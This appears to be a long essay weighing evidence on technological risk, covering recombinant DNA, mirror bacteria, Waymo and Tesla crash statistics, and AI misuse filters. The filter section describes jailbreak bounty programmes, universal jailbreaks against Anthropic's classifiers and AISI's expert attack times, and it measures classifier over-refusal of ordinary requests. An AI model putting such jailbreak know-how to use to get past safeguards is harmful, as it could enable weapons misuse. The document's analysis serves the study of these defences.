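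The order of events also supports the critics. The NIH published its first plan for a risk-assessment programme in April 1979, four months after the major relaxation, and the reports of the polyoma experiments appeared that year. Those published results cannot have caused the relaxation, though they supported it afterwards. The meetings at Falmouth and Ascot, where experts reasoned from what they already knew, mattered more at the time.

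None of this shows that politics produced the finding on K-12. EMBO wanted a reassuring answer, but its wishes could not affect whether mouse cells became infected. Some people with no career in the field also came to accept the research. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called a six-month halt to P3 and P4 work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology while a board of residents studied the risks. The members included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating-oil business, and none of them knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. In January 1977, five months before Falmouth, and after hearing more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended allowing the work under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions.

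Politics seems to explain how fast the rules were relaxed better than it explains why gene splicing in E. coli K-12 turned out to be safe. It also mattered that the rules came in grades that the NIH could lower one at a time, which made the early overestimate of the danger fairly easy to correct, as Collingridge would have wanted. EMBO's sister laboratory in Heidelberg had more trouble, because its new high-containment building was hardly needed by the time it was ready.

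### Field trials and weapons

The evidence on K-12 was about a weak bacterium that scientists meant to keep indoors, so it could not settle what would happen when they deliberately released an altered organism. In the early 1980s, researchers wanted to test "ice-minus", a bacterium modified to protect crops from frost, in the open. It had to survive outside to be useful, and biological containment prevented that. According to the National Library of Medicine, public concern about the bacterium's environmental effects delayed approval for several years.

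The Falmouth experts had asked whether a harmless bacterium might become dangerous by accident. Their answer gives little reassurance about weapons, since a government could start with a dangerous bacterium and try to make it worse. When Science for the People's *Decoding Biotechnology* (1985) returned to the subject, it included separate articles on biological warfare, ice-minus and safety, the last under the heading "Where did the hazards go?"

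### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence shows that they would not be exceptionally dangerous. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Known life builds its proteins from left-handed components and its DNA from right-handed ones, and a mirror bacterium would do the reverse. Immune systems, viruses and predators recognise molecules partly by shape, so they might fail to stop it. Several of the 38 had once regarded a mirror organism as a long-term goal. They changed their minds because of their own analysis, which was based mostly on existing experiments and established biology, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*.

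The Asilomar scientists had paused to work out how to proceed. The 2024 article does not accept containment as a justification for the experiment, even with safeguards built into the organism. An equivalent of the polyoma experiment is also hard to imagine. Rowe and Martin could put a mouse virus into a weak bacterium and learn about more dangerous combinations. Researchers can test how immune cells respond to individual mirror molecules, but to test a whole mirror bacterium they would first have to make one. *Mirror Life* (2026), a strategy from the American research institute RAND, therefore rejects the usual practice of watching a technology develop and managing its harms as they appear. According to the summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, adjusting the rules along the way would not help much either, because there would be few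 reliable early warnings.

As of 2026 nobody has created mirror life, and in 2024 the scientists put it at least a decade away. A Russian-language news report, KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, says that the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers also issued a warning this year and that specialists met in Singapore on 28 September to discuss the risks. It also reports that, according to British government advisers, a mirror structure might help a bacterium evade immunity but also make it less able to infect ordinary cells. That uncertainty would be a reason to experiment if a mistake were reversible, but RAND expects that it would not be.

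People who accept the ban on mirror organisms still have to decide which earlier steps to allow. Individual mirror molecules could be used as longer-lasting drugs, but some of them would also be parts of a mirror cell. RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* finds no established mechanism for deciding which of this research to restrict and which only to monitor.

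## Driverless cars

Cars crash often enough that experience should settle some arguments about automated driving. The leading companies disagree on two points. Tesla sells cars whose software steers, brakes and accelerates while the owner watches the road, and it expects to improve that software through updates until nobody has to watch. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving project, removed the driver early, but only in areas it had mapped in detail. It opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020.

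An advantage of Tesla's approach is that customers' cars encounter more roads and more unusual situations than a taxi fleet can. Its weakness is that it relies on drivers to supervise the software. According to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), this supervision is so monotonous that drivers' attention fades, and many drivers trust the software too much. A system that improves but still needs supervision could therefore become more dangerous for a while, because drivers relax too early.

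The companies also disagree about sensors. Tesla relies on cameras, while Waymo adds radar and lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. People drive by sight, so cameras should in principle be enough, and they are cheap enough to fit to every car. Adding other sensors gives the car a back-up that fails for different reasons. Low sun, for example, can blind a camera but not a radar. According to DSHR's Blog (2026), Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov doubts that cameras alone can reach Waymo's safety record, while Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, insists that Waymo "never had a chance".

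### How many miles prove a rate

Suppose a car has the same small chance *r* of a fatal crash in every mile, whatever happened in the miles before. Its chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which is very nearly e^(−rn). A company that wants to claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that its rate is below *r* needs a clean record so long that a car with rate *r* would have only a 5 per cent chance of matching it:

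e^(−rn) = 0.05, so n = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 / r

About 1.09 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. Putting that rate into the formula shows that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate that they are as safe as human drivers. Kalra and Paddock (2016) made this figure well known in *Driving to safety*. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Showing that a car is a fifth safer than human drivers would take roughly 5 billion miles, because it takes dozens of deaths to distinguish so small a difference from luck. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving alone before putting the cars on sale.

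The requirement falls quickly as events become more common. The first three rates below are Waymo's estimates for human drivers on the city streets where it operates, and the last is the national average.

| Event | Rate for human drivers | Miles needed without one |
|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 3.77 per million miles | 0.8 million |
| Crash that sets off an airbag | 1.61 per million miles | 1.9 million |
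| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 per million miles | 14 million |
| Death | 1.09 per 100 million miles | 275 million |

Within weeks of the first RAND report, the safety engineer Peter Bishop proposed a way around the problem. *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (Bishop 2016) suggests counting crashes rather than deaths, which would require about a million miles of driving, a figure Bishop read from RAND's graph. Seat belts and airbags would still stop most crashes from becoming fatal. Aviation regulators had used the same method to estimate how often both engines would shut down from how often one did. The method works only if a driverless car's crashes are fatal about as often as a human driver's, which might not be true if the car makes different mistakes.

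For some software even the common failures are too rare to count. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recalled that their interest began with requirements for a failure probability below one in a billion per hour. To show this by the formula above, one machine would have to run without failure for about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, argued that no feasible amount of testing can support such a claim. If engineers begin with no useful opinion about the failure rate, and the system runs for *t* hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *s* hours without failing is *t*/(*t* + *s*). A year without failure therefore justifies even odds of another year without failure, and very little confidence about the next thousand years. Good development methods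 and back-up programs can add confidence, but in their view not nearly enough to support the claim.

Car safety is easier to test. Assuming an average speed of 30 miles an hour, the American death rate is about one per 3 million hours of driving, some 300 times the limit of one per billion hours. A large fleet can drive enough hours to check a rate that high.

### Waymo's count

Waymo's researchers have repeatedly compared its driverless cars with human drivers as the mileage has grown. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues) covered 7.1 million driverless miles to October 2023 and found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, against 2.80 for human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and sorted the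 crashes into eleven types. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* gives the main results as 85 per cent fewer serious injuries, 92 per cent fewer pedestrian crashes and 96 per cent fewer crashes at intersections.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo publishes how many fewer crashes its cars had than human drivers would have had over the same distance, both as a number and as a percentage. The counts below are calculated from those figures. The intervals allow for chance variation in Waymo's crashes but treat the human crash rate as exact.

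| Outcome | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

These differences are too large to be due to chance, so if the figures are misleading, the problem must be in what Waymo counts or in what it compares the count with.

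Waymo's crash data come from reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator. Waymo counts every crash of the relevant severity in which another party made contact with its car, regardless of fault, unless the car was legally parked. It calculates the human crash rate for comparison by dividing police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles by the miles people drove in the same counties, excluding freeways. It then gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its own cars drive most.

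### Objections to the benchmark

People do not report every crash to the police, so Waymo raises the human rate of injury crashes to account for unreported ones. It uses a national estimate that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported, but concedes that the true share may differ between cities. Without this correction, the human rate falls from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 is still 74 per cent lower. Waymo does not correct the human rates for crashes that deploy airbags or cause serious injuries.

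Location matters more. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but 1.95 in Phoenix, so a careless choice of streets could create or hide a large difference between human and driverless crash rates. Waymo's weighting corrects for much of this, but it cannot adjust for the time of day, because the public figures on human mileage are annual averages. The comparison also covers little driving in snow, because none of the five areas gets much.

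Some critics object to comparing the cars with the average human driver, because that average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and many who drive old cars. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the criticism that comparing expensive new vehicles with this group mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo answers that it wants to know how its cars change the roads as they are now, drunk drivers included. It has also worked with the insurer Swiss Re on a comparison with people in the newest cars. It would like to compare itself with taxi drivers too, but says that nobody publishes the data.

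Waymo's answer is good enough for a city deciding whether to admit the service, but less useful to a passenger whose alternative is a sober professional driver in a recent car. But the objection about braking does not fit the crash types well. Emergency braking mainly prevents a car from running into the one ahead, and front-to-rear crashes with injuries fell by only 48 per cent, no doubt partly because other drivers can still hit a Waymo from behind. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell much more, from an expected 404 to 15.

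A company's assessment of its own product also needs an outside check, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) published one in July 2026, using federal reports from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers removed duplicates, crashes with the automation switched off and incidents that were not crashes. They then judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each remaining crash to the police. Of the 736 crashes, 22 per cent met that standard, including 64 involving Waymo's driverless cars over about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

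That is a reduction of 68 per cent. For injury crashes the reduction was 81 per cent, close to Waymo's own figure. The results varied by city. IIHS found 76 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers had in Phoenix, 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco, and slightly more in Austin, where Waymo had driven little. Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. Much of the difference is probably because IIHS also counted crashes that damaged only property, but the difference isn't apparent from the headline figure. IIHS made its own judgements, but Waymo supplied both the mileage and the reports of its own crashes.

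Phil Koopman, a vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, complains that summary figures can serve as publicity and play down unusual failures, traffic jams and minor incidents. Infobae counts 797 crashes in six months of Waymo's federal reports, under a rule that covers almost any contact. Waymo calculates that in 41 per cent of its reported collisions, each vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mile an hour. Koopman still has a point about acceptance, because officials in several large cities resist the service over blocked traffic and lost driving jobs, and fewer injuries would not resolve either concern.

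### Tesla's figures

Tesla's best-known figure measures drivers and software working together in its supervised cars. Fortune (2026) reports the company's claim of one crash for every 6.36 million miles driven with Autopilot engaged in the third quarter of 2025. When an owner grabs the wheel and avoids a lorry, the trip still counts as safe miles, and the public cannot tell how often that happens. Owners also choose where to switch the system on. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how the software would perform alone, which Tesla must establish to justify its approach.

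Supervision can fail as well. The Associated Press's *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026) describes an NHTSA investigation of a Tesla that was using an automated driving feature when it hit a house in Texas at high speed and killed a 76-year-old woman inside.

In June 2025 Tesla launched a taxi service in Austin with about a dozen cars, each carrying an employee to monitor it. Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) counted 14 crashes from the company's filings. The news site Electrek calculated a rate of one crash every 57,000 miles, based on an estimated 800,000 miles driven, and called this "a fundamental performance gap", according to Fortune (2026). Tesla's own figures imply that human drivers crash about a quarter as often.

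That comparison is weaker than it sounds. Several of the 14 crashes were bumps at 1 to 4 miles an hour, which human drivers seldom report. Fourteen crashes are also consistent with a rate anywhere from one per 34,000 miles to one per 105,000, a range that includes Electrek's earlier estimate of one reported crash per 98,600 miles for Waymo. The monitors must have prevented some crashes, which makes Tesla's rate look better than it would without them, but Tesla has not published how many. Nobody outside Tesla can say whether this effect is larger than that of counting minor bumps.

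Tesla began running cars without an employee aboard in January 2026. By 18 October the cars had driven 3.1 million miles, and Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) repeats the company's claim that they had injured nobody, while human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes over the same distance. This would be strong evidence if injury crashes were counted by the same rule for both. A fleet with the human injury crash rate would have less than one chance in 8,000 of having none, and the result would put Tesla's rate at least 67 per cent below the human one. The absence of pedestrian or cyclist crashes is weak evidence, because Tesla expected only 0.52 of them from human drivers, who would have had none about 59 per cent of the time.

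Tesla counts an injury only when its car makes the first contact. It left out a crash in which a vehicle hit an SUV and knocked it into a stopped robotaxi, and the occupant of the first vehicle went to hospital. Waymo would count that crash. Tesla's benchmark for human drivers works out at 2.9 injury crashes per million miles, close to the 3.25 that Waymo uses for Austin, which includes crashes regardless of fault. This suggests, though it does not prove, that Tesla applied its first-contact rule to its own crashes but not to those of human drivers. If Tesla left out only the SUV crash, including it would still leave Tesla's rate at least 48 per cent below its human benchmark.

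The services also do different kinds of driving. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026) finds that the median speed before the crash in Tesla's 43 robotaxi reports was 1 mile an hour, and that none of the crashes happened on a highway. The Cybercab is Tesla's two-seat taxi without pedals or a steering wheel. Prototypes with a wheel and a test driver had four further crashes in September, one at 53 miles an hour and two with minor injuries. Tesla's driverless total does not include the miles these prototypes drove. Tesla withheld its written accounts of all four crashes as confidential business information, so outsiders cannot tell who caused the crashes.

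"Driverless" also means different things at Tesla and Waymo. UA.News' *Five Tesla robotaxi crashes recorded during remote control* (2026) describes five collisions that happened after a remote operator had taken control of a Tesla. Waymo told a senator that its remote staff advise the car, which can reject the advice. It described one exception, a tool for moving a blocked car at up to 2 miles an hour, and said nobody had used it outside training.

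NHTSA has opened other inquiries. In *Tesla's Cybercab is under federal investigation almost immediately after hitting the streets*, Holt (2026) reports that the agency is reviewing the data Tesla used to certify that the vehicle meets federal standards. In October, based on four reports and three videos, the agency began looking into claims that the robotaxis speed in school zones, according to AutoSpies' *NHTSA Opens Probe For Tesla Robotaxis Speeding And Ignoring School Zones*. Opening an inquiry does not establish fault, but school-zone speeding is a good example of conduct that would not show up in injury counts for a long time.

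Requiring companies to publish their mileage could remove much of this confusion. Federal law requires them to report crashes but not miles, and IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo because only Waymo volunteered its driverless mileage. When Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles in December 2026, Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish whether the total included supervised ones. The requirement would be a process rule of the kind Casper and colleagues want for AI, and it would be easy to follow because the cars already record the distance.

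### Deaths, sensors and software updates

The miles driven so far provide good evidence that Waymo's service has far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same streets. The data also suggests fewer serious injuries, but that evidence is based on only three crashes.

The question about deaths is still open. Waymo puts deaths and serious injuries in one category, and Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) notes that it has too few miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths in 271 million miles. Even with no deaths, Waymo would be just short of the 275 million-mile threshold. The national rate is also a poor standard for a service on city streets, because it includes rural roads and freeways. Bishop's shortcut gives some reason for optimism, since Waymo's reduction is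 larger for serious crashes than for minor ones.

The dispute over sensors is no closer to being settled. Waymo's record shows that a service using cameras, radar and lidar can be safe, but not that it needs all three. Tesla differs from Waymo in its software, maps, speeds and use of remote operators as well as its sensors, so a worse record at Tesla would not prove that cameras alone are inadequate. A good record would be more decisive, because one safe camera-only service would refute the claim that such a service is impossible. To show that its injury rate is below Waymo's 0.67 per million miles, Tesla would need to drive about 4.5 million miles on comparable streets without an injury crash, as counted by Waymo's rule. Its fleet can drive that far in months.

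The dispute over supervised driving has changed but not ended. Waymo reached a large driverless service years before Tesla. Tesla now runs its own driverless taxis inside fixed areas, much as Waymo did, but its supporters can reply that the software was developed through use in customers' cars. Both descriptions are fair, and crash counts give no basis for choosing between them.

Waymo's cars drove the 271 million miles on many versions of its software, which complicates all these totals. Subtracting Waymo's March 2026 figures from its June figures isolates one quarter, in which its cars drove 50.7 million miles. They had about 27 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had 161, a reduction of 83 per cent with an interval from 76 to 89. A quarter is therefore long enough to check whether recent software still prevents injuries, but far too short to check whether it prevents deaths.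 A quarter without any deaths would rule out only death rates above 5.9 per 100 million miles, more than five times the national average. At that pace, Waymo would have to leave its software unchanged for 16 months to reach 275 million miles.

Combining data from all the versions avoids the wait but assumes that no update made the car more dangerous. How reasonable that assumption is depends on what the engineers knew before the update. A December 2025 post to a mailing list for safety engineers, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, makes the general point that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on the confidence one could justify beforehand. The formula also assumes that crashes happen independently, but an update can put the same new fault into thousands of cars overnight. Waymo uses a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, to decide whether to release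 each version. Crash figures can be used to check that decision only after the cars are on the road.

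## Filters against misuse of AI models

People constantly try to make AI models give answers that developers forbid, so evidence about safeguards against misuse builds up faster than evidence about fatal crashes. Developers have two main ways to keep a chatbot from helping someone make a weapon. They can train the model to refuse, and they can run classifiers, which are separate and usually smaller AI models that score each request and answer for danger and block those that score too high. A prompt that gets past these safeguards is called a jailbreak.

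Trained refusals add nothing to the cost of running a model, and a more capable model should be better at recognising bad requests. Supporters of filters argue that a model trained to be helpful is easy to persuade, while a second model can be trained specifically to detect misuse, and its developer can retrain it without changing the first. Sceptics expect determined attackers to get past either safeguard.

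These views make different predictions, and a developer can test most of them without waiting for a disaster. It can pay outsiders a bounty for each failure they find, which produces enough failures to compare. It can measure false alarms in ordinary traffic. When it finds a weakness, it can retrain the classifier, deploy the fix for every user within days or weeks, and invite the outsiders to attack it again.

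### Anthropic's classifiers

The best-documented filters belong to Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company's researchers built them. They first wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content to allow, such as recipes for mustard, and to block, such as recipes for mustard gas. They then had a language model generate large numbers of requests and answers of each kind, in many languages and styles, and trained two classifiers on them. One checks the request, and the other scores the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway.

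Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most of the dangerous questions in a field. The company worries most about universal jailbreaks because a novice attempting a long technical process would need many reliable answers. About 183 people took an active part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. They submitted 113 reports, none of which contained answers to all ten test questions, even at half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, which made it useless as a product.

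The researchers then built a practical version, aimed at chemical weapons, and tested it on automatically generated attacks. Claude's trained refusals alone blocked 14 per cent of them, and adding the classifiers raised that to more than 95 per cent. The classifiers increased the computing power needed by 23.7 per cent and refusals of real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. The increase in refusals was about 19 in a sample of 5,000 conversations, too few to distinguish from chance.

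Sharma and colleagues also added the safeguards one at a time to measure the effect of each, which is hard to infer from a year of deployment without incidents. In a sample of the human testers' prompts, about 16 per cent of attacks succeeded against a model with no safety training and 14 per cent against one trained to refuse. Adding the request classifier cut the rate to 2 per cent, and adding both classifiers cut it to 0.5 per cent. The testers wrote these prompts to beat the classifiers, so the comparison probably doesn't overstate how well the filters work.

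In February 2025 Anthropic opened a filtered Claude to the public for a week and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. For five days nobody got it to answer all eight. Over the last two days four participants did, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid the four $55,000 in total. It had announced prizes only on the third day, so part of the delay may have come from weak incentives. But the challenge was also easier than a real attack, because participants learned at once whether an answer was good enough and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. Normally it would investigate persistent offenders and repair the weakness.

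Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, was disappointed that Anthropic had made a universal jailbreak the goal. He thought a method that got answers to only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues support their choice with a simple model in which an attacker has a 60 per cent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a process. If the steps are independent, an attacker who needs ten detailed answers gets all ten about 0.6 per cent of the time (0.6¹⁰). Independence is as doubtful here as it was for aircraft engines, because an attacker who has extracted six answers has probably learned something that helps with the seventh, and may find the rest in a library.

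### The cheaper version

Further testing exposed weaknesses in the first classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the replacement, which judges each answer together with the request that prompted it. To save money, a probe screens every exchange and passes the most suspicious 5.5 per cent or so to a classifier that uses more computing. The probe needs very little computing because it is a simple formula applied to the internal numbers that Claude computes anyway as it writes. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computing at about 1 per cent.

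Testers attacked the final system for 1,736 hours and found no universal jailbreak. The table compares this system with a rebuilt version of the 2025 design and two intermediate designs. A serious weakness here means an attack that got a system to answer more than five of the eight test questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Attempts | Serious weaknesses | Refusals in real traffic |
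|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Request and answer judged together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without the probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with the probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The final system has the lowest rate of weaknesses per attempt, but that rate is based on only one weakness. If the system were no stronger than the 2025 design, there would still be about a 15 per cent chance that it had at most one of the 14 weaknesses found across the two. The saving in computing costs is far more certain. Anthropic also advertises 87 per cent fewer false refusals, which compares the final system's 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent in the 2025 paper. The reduction is just under a third when measured against the rebuilt version of the 2025 design, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

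Bounty hunters also found no universal jailbreak in the two-stage system without the probe. Experts outside the bounty programme did find one, with substantial effort and automated tools. An unclaimed bounty is therefore weaker evidence of security than it appears, because the best attackers may not have taken part.

### Hours of expert effort

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has its own specialists attack safeguards and records how long they take. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two systems released six months apart. The specialists needed ten minutes to reliably get answers to forbidden biology questions from one system and more than seven hours from the other, about 40 times as long. They have found a universal jailbreak for every system they have tested.

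Makers of safes use a similar measure, the time an expert with good tools needs to open the door. But anyone can copy a published jailbreak without repeating the work, as a burglar must with each safe. AISI's specialists got their ten-minute result by applying a method that was already public. If a jailbreak takes experts seven hours to find, that difficulty protects the model only until somebody shares the method. After that, the model's safety depends on how quickly the developer fixes the flaw.

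The 40-fold gain is also not typical, because biological misuse is one of the best-defended subjects. AISI usually found it much easier to get other kinds of forbidden request through, and basic jailbreaks that anyone can find worked on some recent models. Models differed mostly because of how much work each company had put into its defences. In data from a public attack competition, a model's capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well it resisted attacks (R² = 0.097). This is fairly strong evidence against the hope that more capable models will resist misuse without extra safeguards.

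Several companies have added monitoring to the refusals they train into their models. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI also uses a filter that needs little compute to decide which exchanges to send to one that needs more. AISI credits the recent progress to better training as well as to filters, so filters alone don't explain the gain between its two systems. Filters also do little to prevent misuse of open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without them.

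AISI has continued to break the most strongly defended systems, and in February 2026 it announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against them. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that AISI specialists had recently obtained hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. The earlier seven-hour figure came from a biology test, so comparing the two does not show whether progress has stopped. AISI would have to publish results from the same test on successive models to establish a trend.

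### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers set to block many requests that were probably harmless, and admitted at launch that they were stricter than ideal. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to selected partners for defensive security work. A dispute about a jailbreak led the American government to place export controls on both models on 12 June. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

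According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got past Fable's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities for them and written code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the bypass added little risk. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, though it says government testers also judged its safeguards very strong.

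The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also raises more false alarms during routine programming. *Fable's Return and Fallout* attributes the original order to the Department of Commerce.

The facts in this case did not take years to emerge, but developers and governments had no agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak must be before someone acts. Anthropic is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack, and how easily others can obtain it. If the parties had accepted such a scale in May, they could at least have argued about the jailbreak's score in June.

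Anthropic has since reduced the false alarms. It retuned Fable's biology safeguards in August, and its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that about 85 per cent fewer biology queries were diverted to a weaker model in its tests. For the successor released in September, the company's *Made with Fable 5.1* claims 60 per cent fewer false alarms in cybersecurity. Part of that reduction came from a rule change that now lets users search for software vulnerabilities, but not develop ways to exploit them. Attackers and defenders both do such searches, so whether blocking one counts as a false alarm depends on policy as well as on the classifier's accuracy.

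Users can report false alarms only if they notice them. Anthropic had kept one set of Fable's safeguards invisible, partly because attackers find it harder to probe a filter they cannot see. Two days after the launch, Willison (2026) reproduced the company's apology, which included a promise to show users whenever a safeguard diverted a request.

### Starting again with each model

Anthropic closed one bounty programme in May 2025 and moved its participants the same day to one for the new Claude Opus 4, according to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. A clean record on the old model was not enough, for several reasons. The later probe works on the internal numbers of one model, so engineers have to refit it for the next. A model with new skills, such as finding software vulnerabilities, needs rules that the old constitution did not contain. AISI adds that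 a more capable model can be easier to attack unless its developer also improves the defences.

Much of the work on a filter carries over from one model to another, including the design, the training examples and the collection of known attacks. Sharma and colleagues found that a guarded system's resistance depended mainly on the classifier, and less on the model behind it. Cunningham and colleagues relied on this when they compared filters guarding different Claude models. The assumption is reasonable for neighbouring models, but it covers only resistance to attack, and the harm a breach would do grows with the model's abilities.

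### Whether blocking prevents attacks

A filter can block nearly every dangerous answer and still prevent no attacks, if nobody who asked could have used the answers. Few people want to make a biological weapon and fewer have the skill, so a year without an AI-assisted attack is likely with or without filters. Records of refusals don't show much about whether a filter prevents attacks either. Suppose, to invent a figure, that one request in a million comes from someone planning an attack. A filter that refuses one request in 2,000 will then refuse 500 requests for each attacker it stops, and its operator will seldom know which request was the attacker's.

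Researchers can instead remove the filters and see what people can do. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience for an eight-week trial in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and the leading language models with their safety classifiers off. Participants worked without guidance on tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

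Four people with language models completed the core sequence (5.2 per cent), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95 per cent interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the models could have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplied it by about two and a half. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40 and 19 per cent. With so few successes, the trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect.

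Other results hint that the models helped somewhat. In the group with language models, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, against 55 per cent of the other group, and participants with models generally got further through the steps. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial and estimated that a model raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

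Language models help novices more with work done on a computer than with work at a laboratory bench. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to them raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. Most tests of filters check only written answers, so they may exaggerate what a novice could do in a laboratory.

Taken alone, the trial suggests that mid-2025 models would have enabled little harm by novices even without filters. But it provides no evidence about trained scientists, and the models are now more than a year old. Participants got access to GPT-5 only on day 28 of the 39 sessions. Hong and colleagues themselves warn against treating the result as a worst case, and Anthropic said at Fable's launch that models of Fable's class could add substantially to what malicious users can do. AISI argues more modestly that filters delay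 broad access to a dangerous ability while society prepares for it.

A larger trial with current models could narrow the uncertainty about novices. Researchers would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as Hong and colleagues had, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent.

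## Withholding or releasing language models

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 but at first withheld it from the public. GPT-2 predicts the next word of a text, which it learned to do from 8 million web pages. It could continue almost any opening for a page or more, though it sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses that worried the company, including misleading news articles, impersonation, spam and faked social media posts.

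OpenAI called its decision an experiment and admitted it might be wrong. It knew other groups could reproduce GPT-2 but hoped few would do so at first, which would give researchers time to discuss what such models might do.

### The argument over GPT-2

Many language researchers disliked the decision. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, summarized their complaints the next day, which were that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it for publicity. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, objected that OpenAI had shown the full model to journalists but not to academics, and had published a list of risks without a rigorous assessment of them.

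EFF also rejected OpenAI's comparison with responsible disclosure, the practice of keeping a software flaw secret until its maker has fixed it. EFF argued that no manufacturer could fix the public's susceptibility to fake news, and that waiting would make things worse because powerful institutions would reproduce the model while most people remained unaware of the danger.

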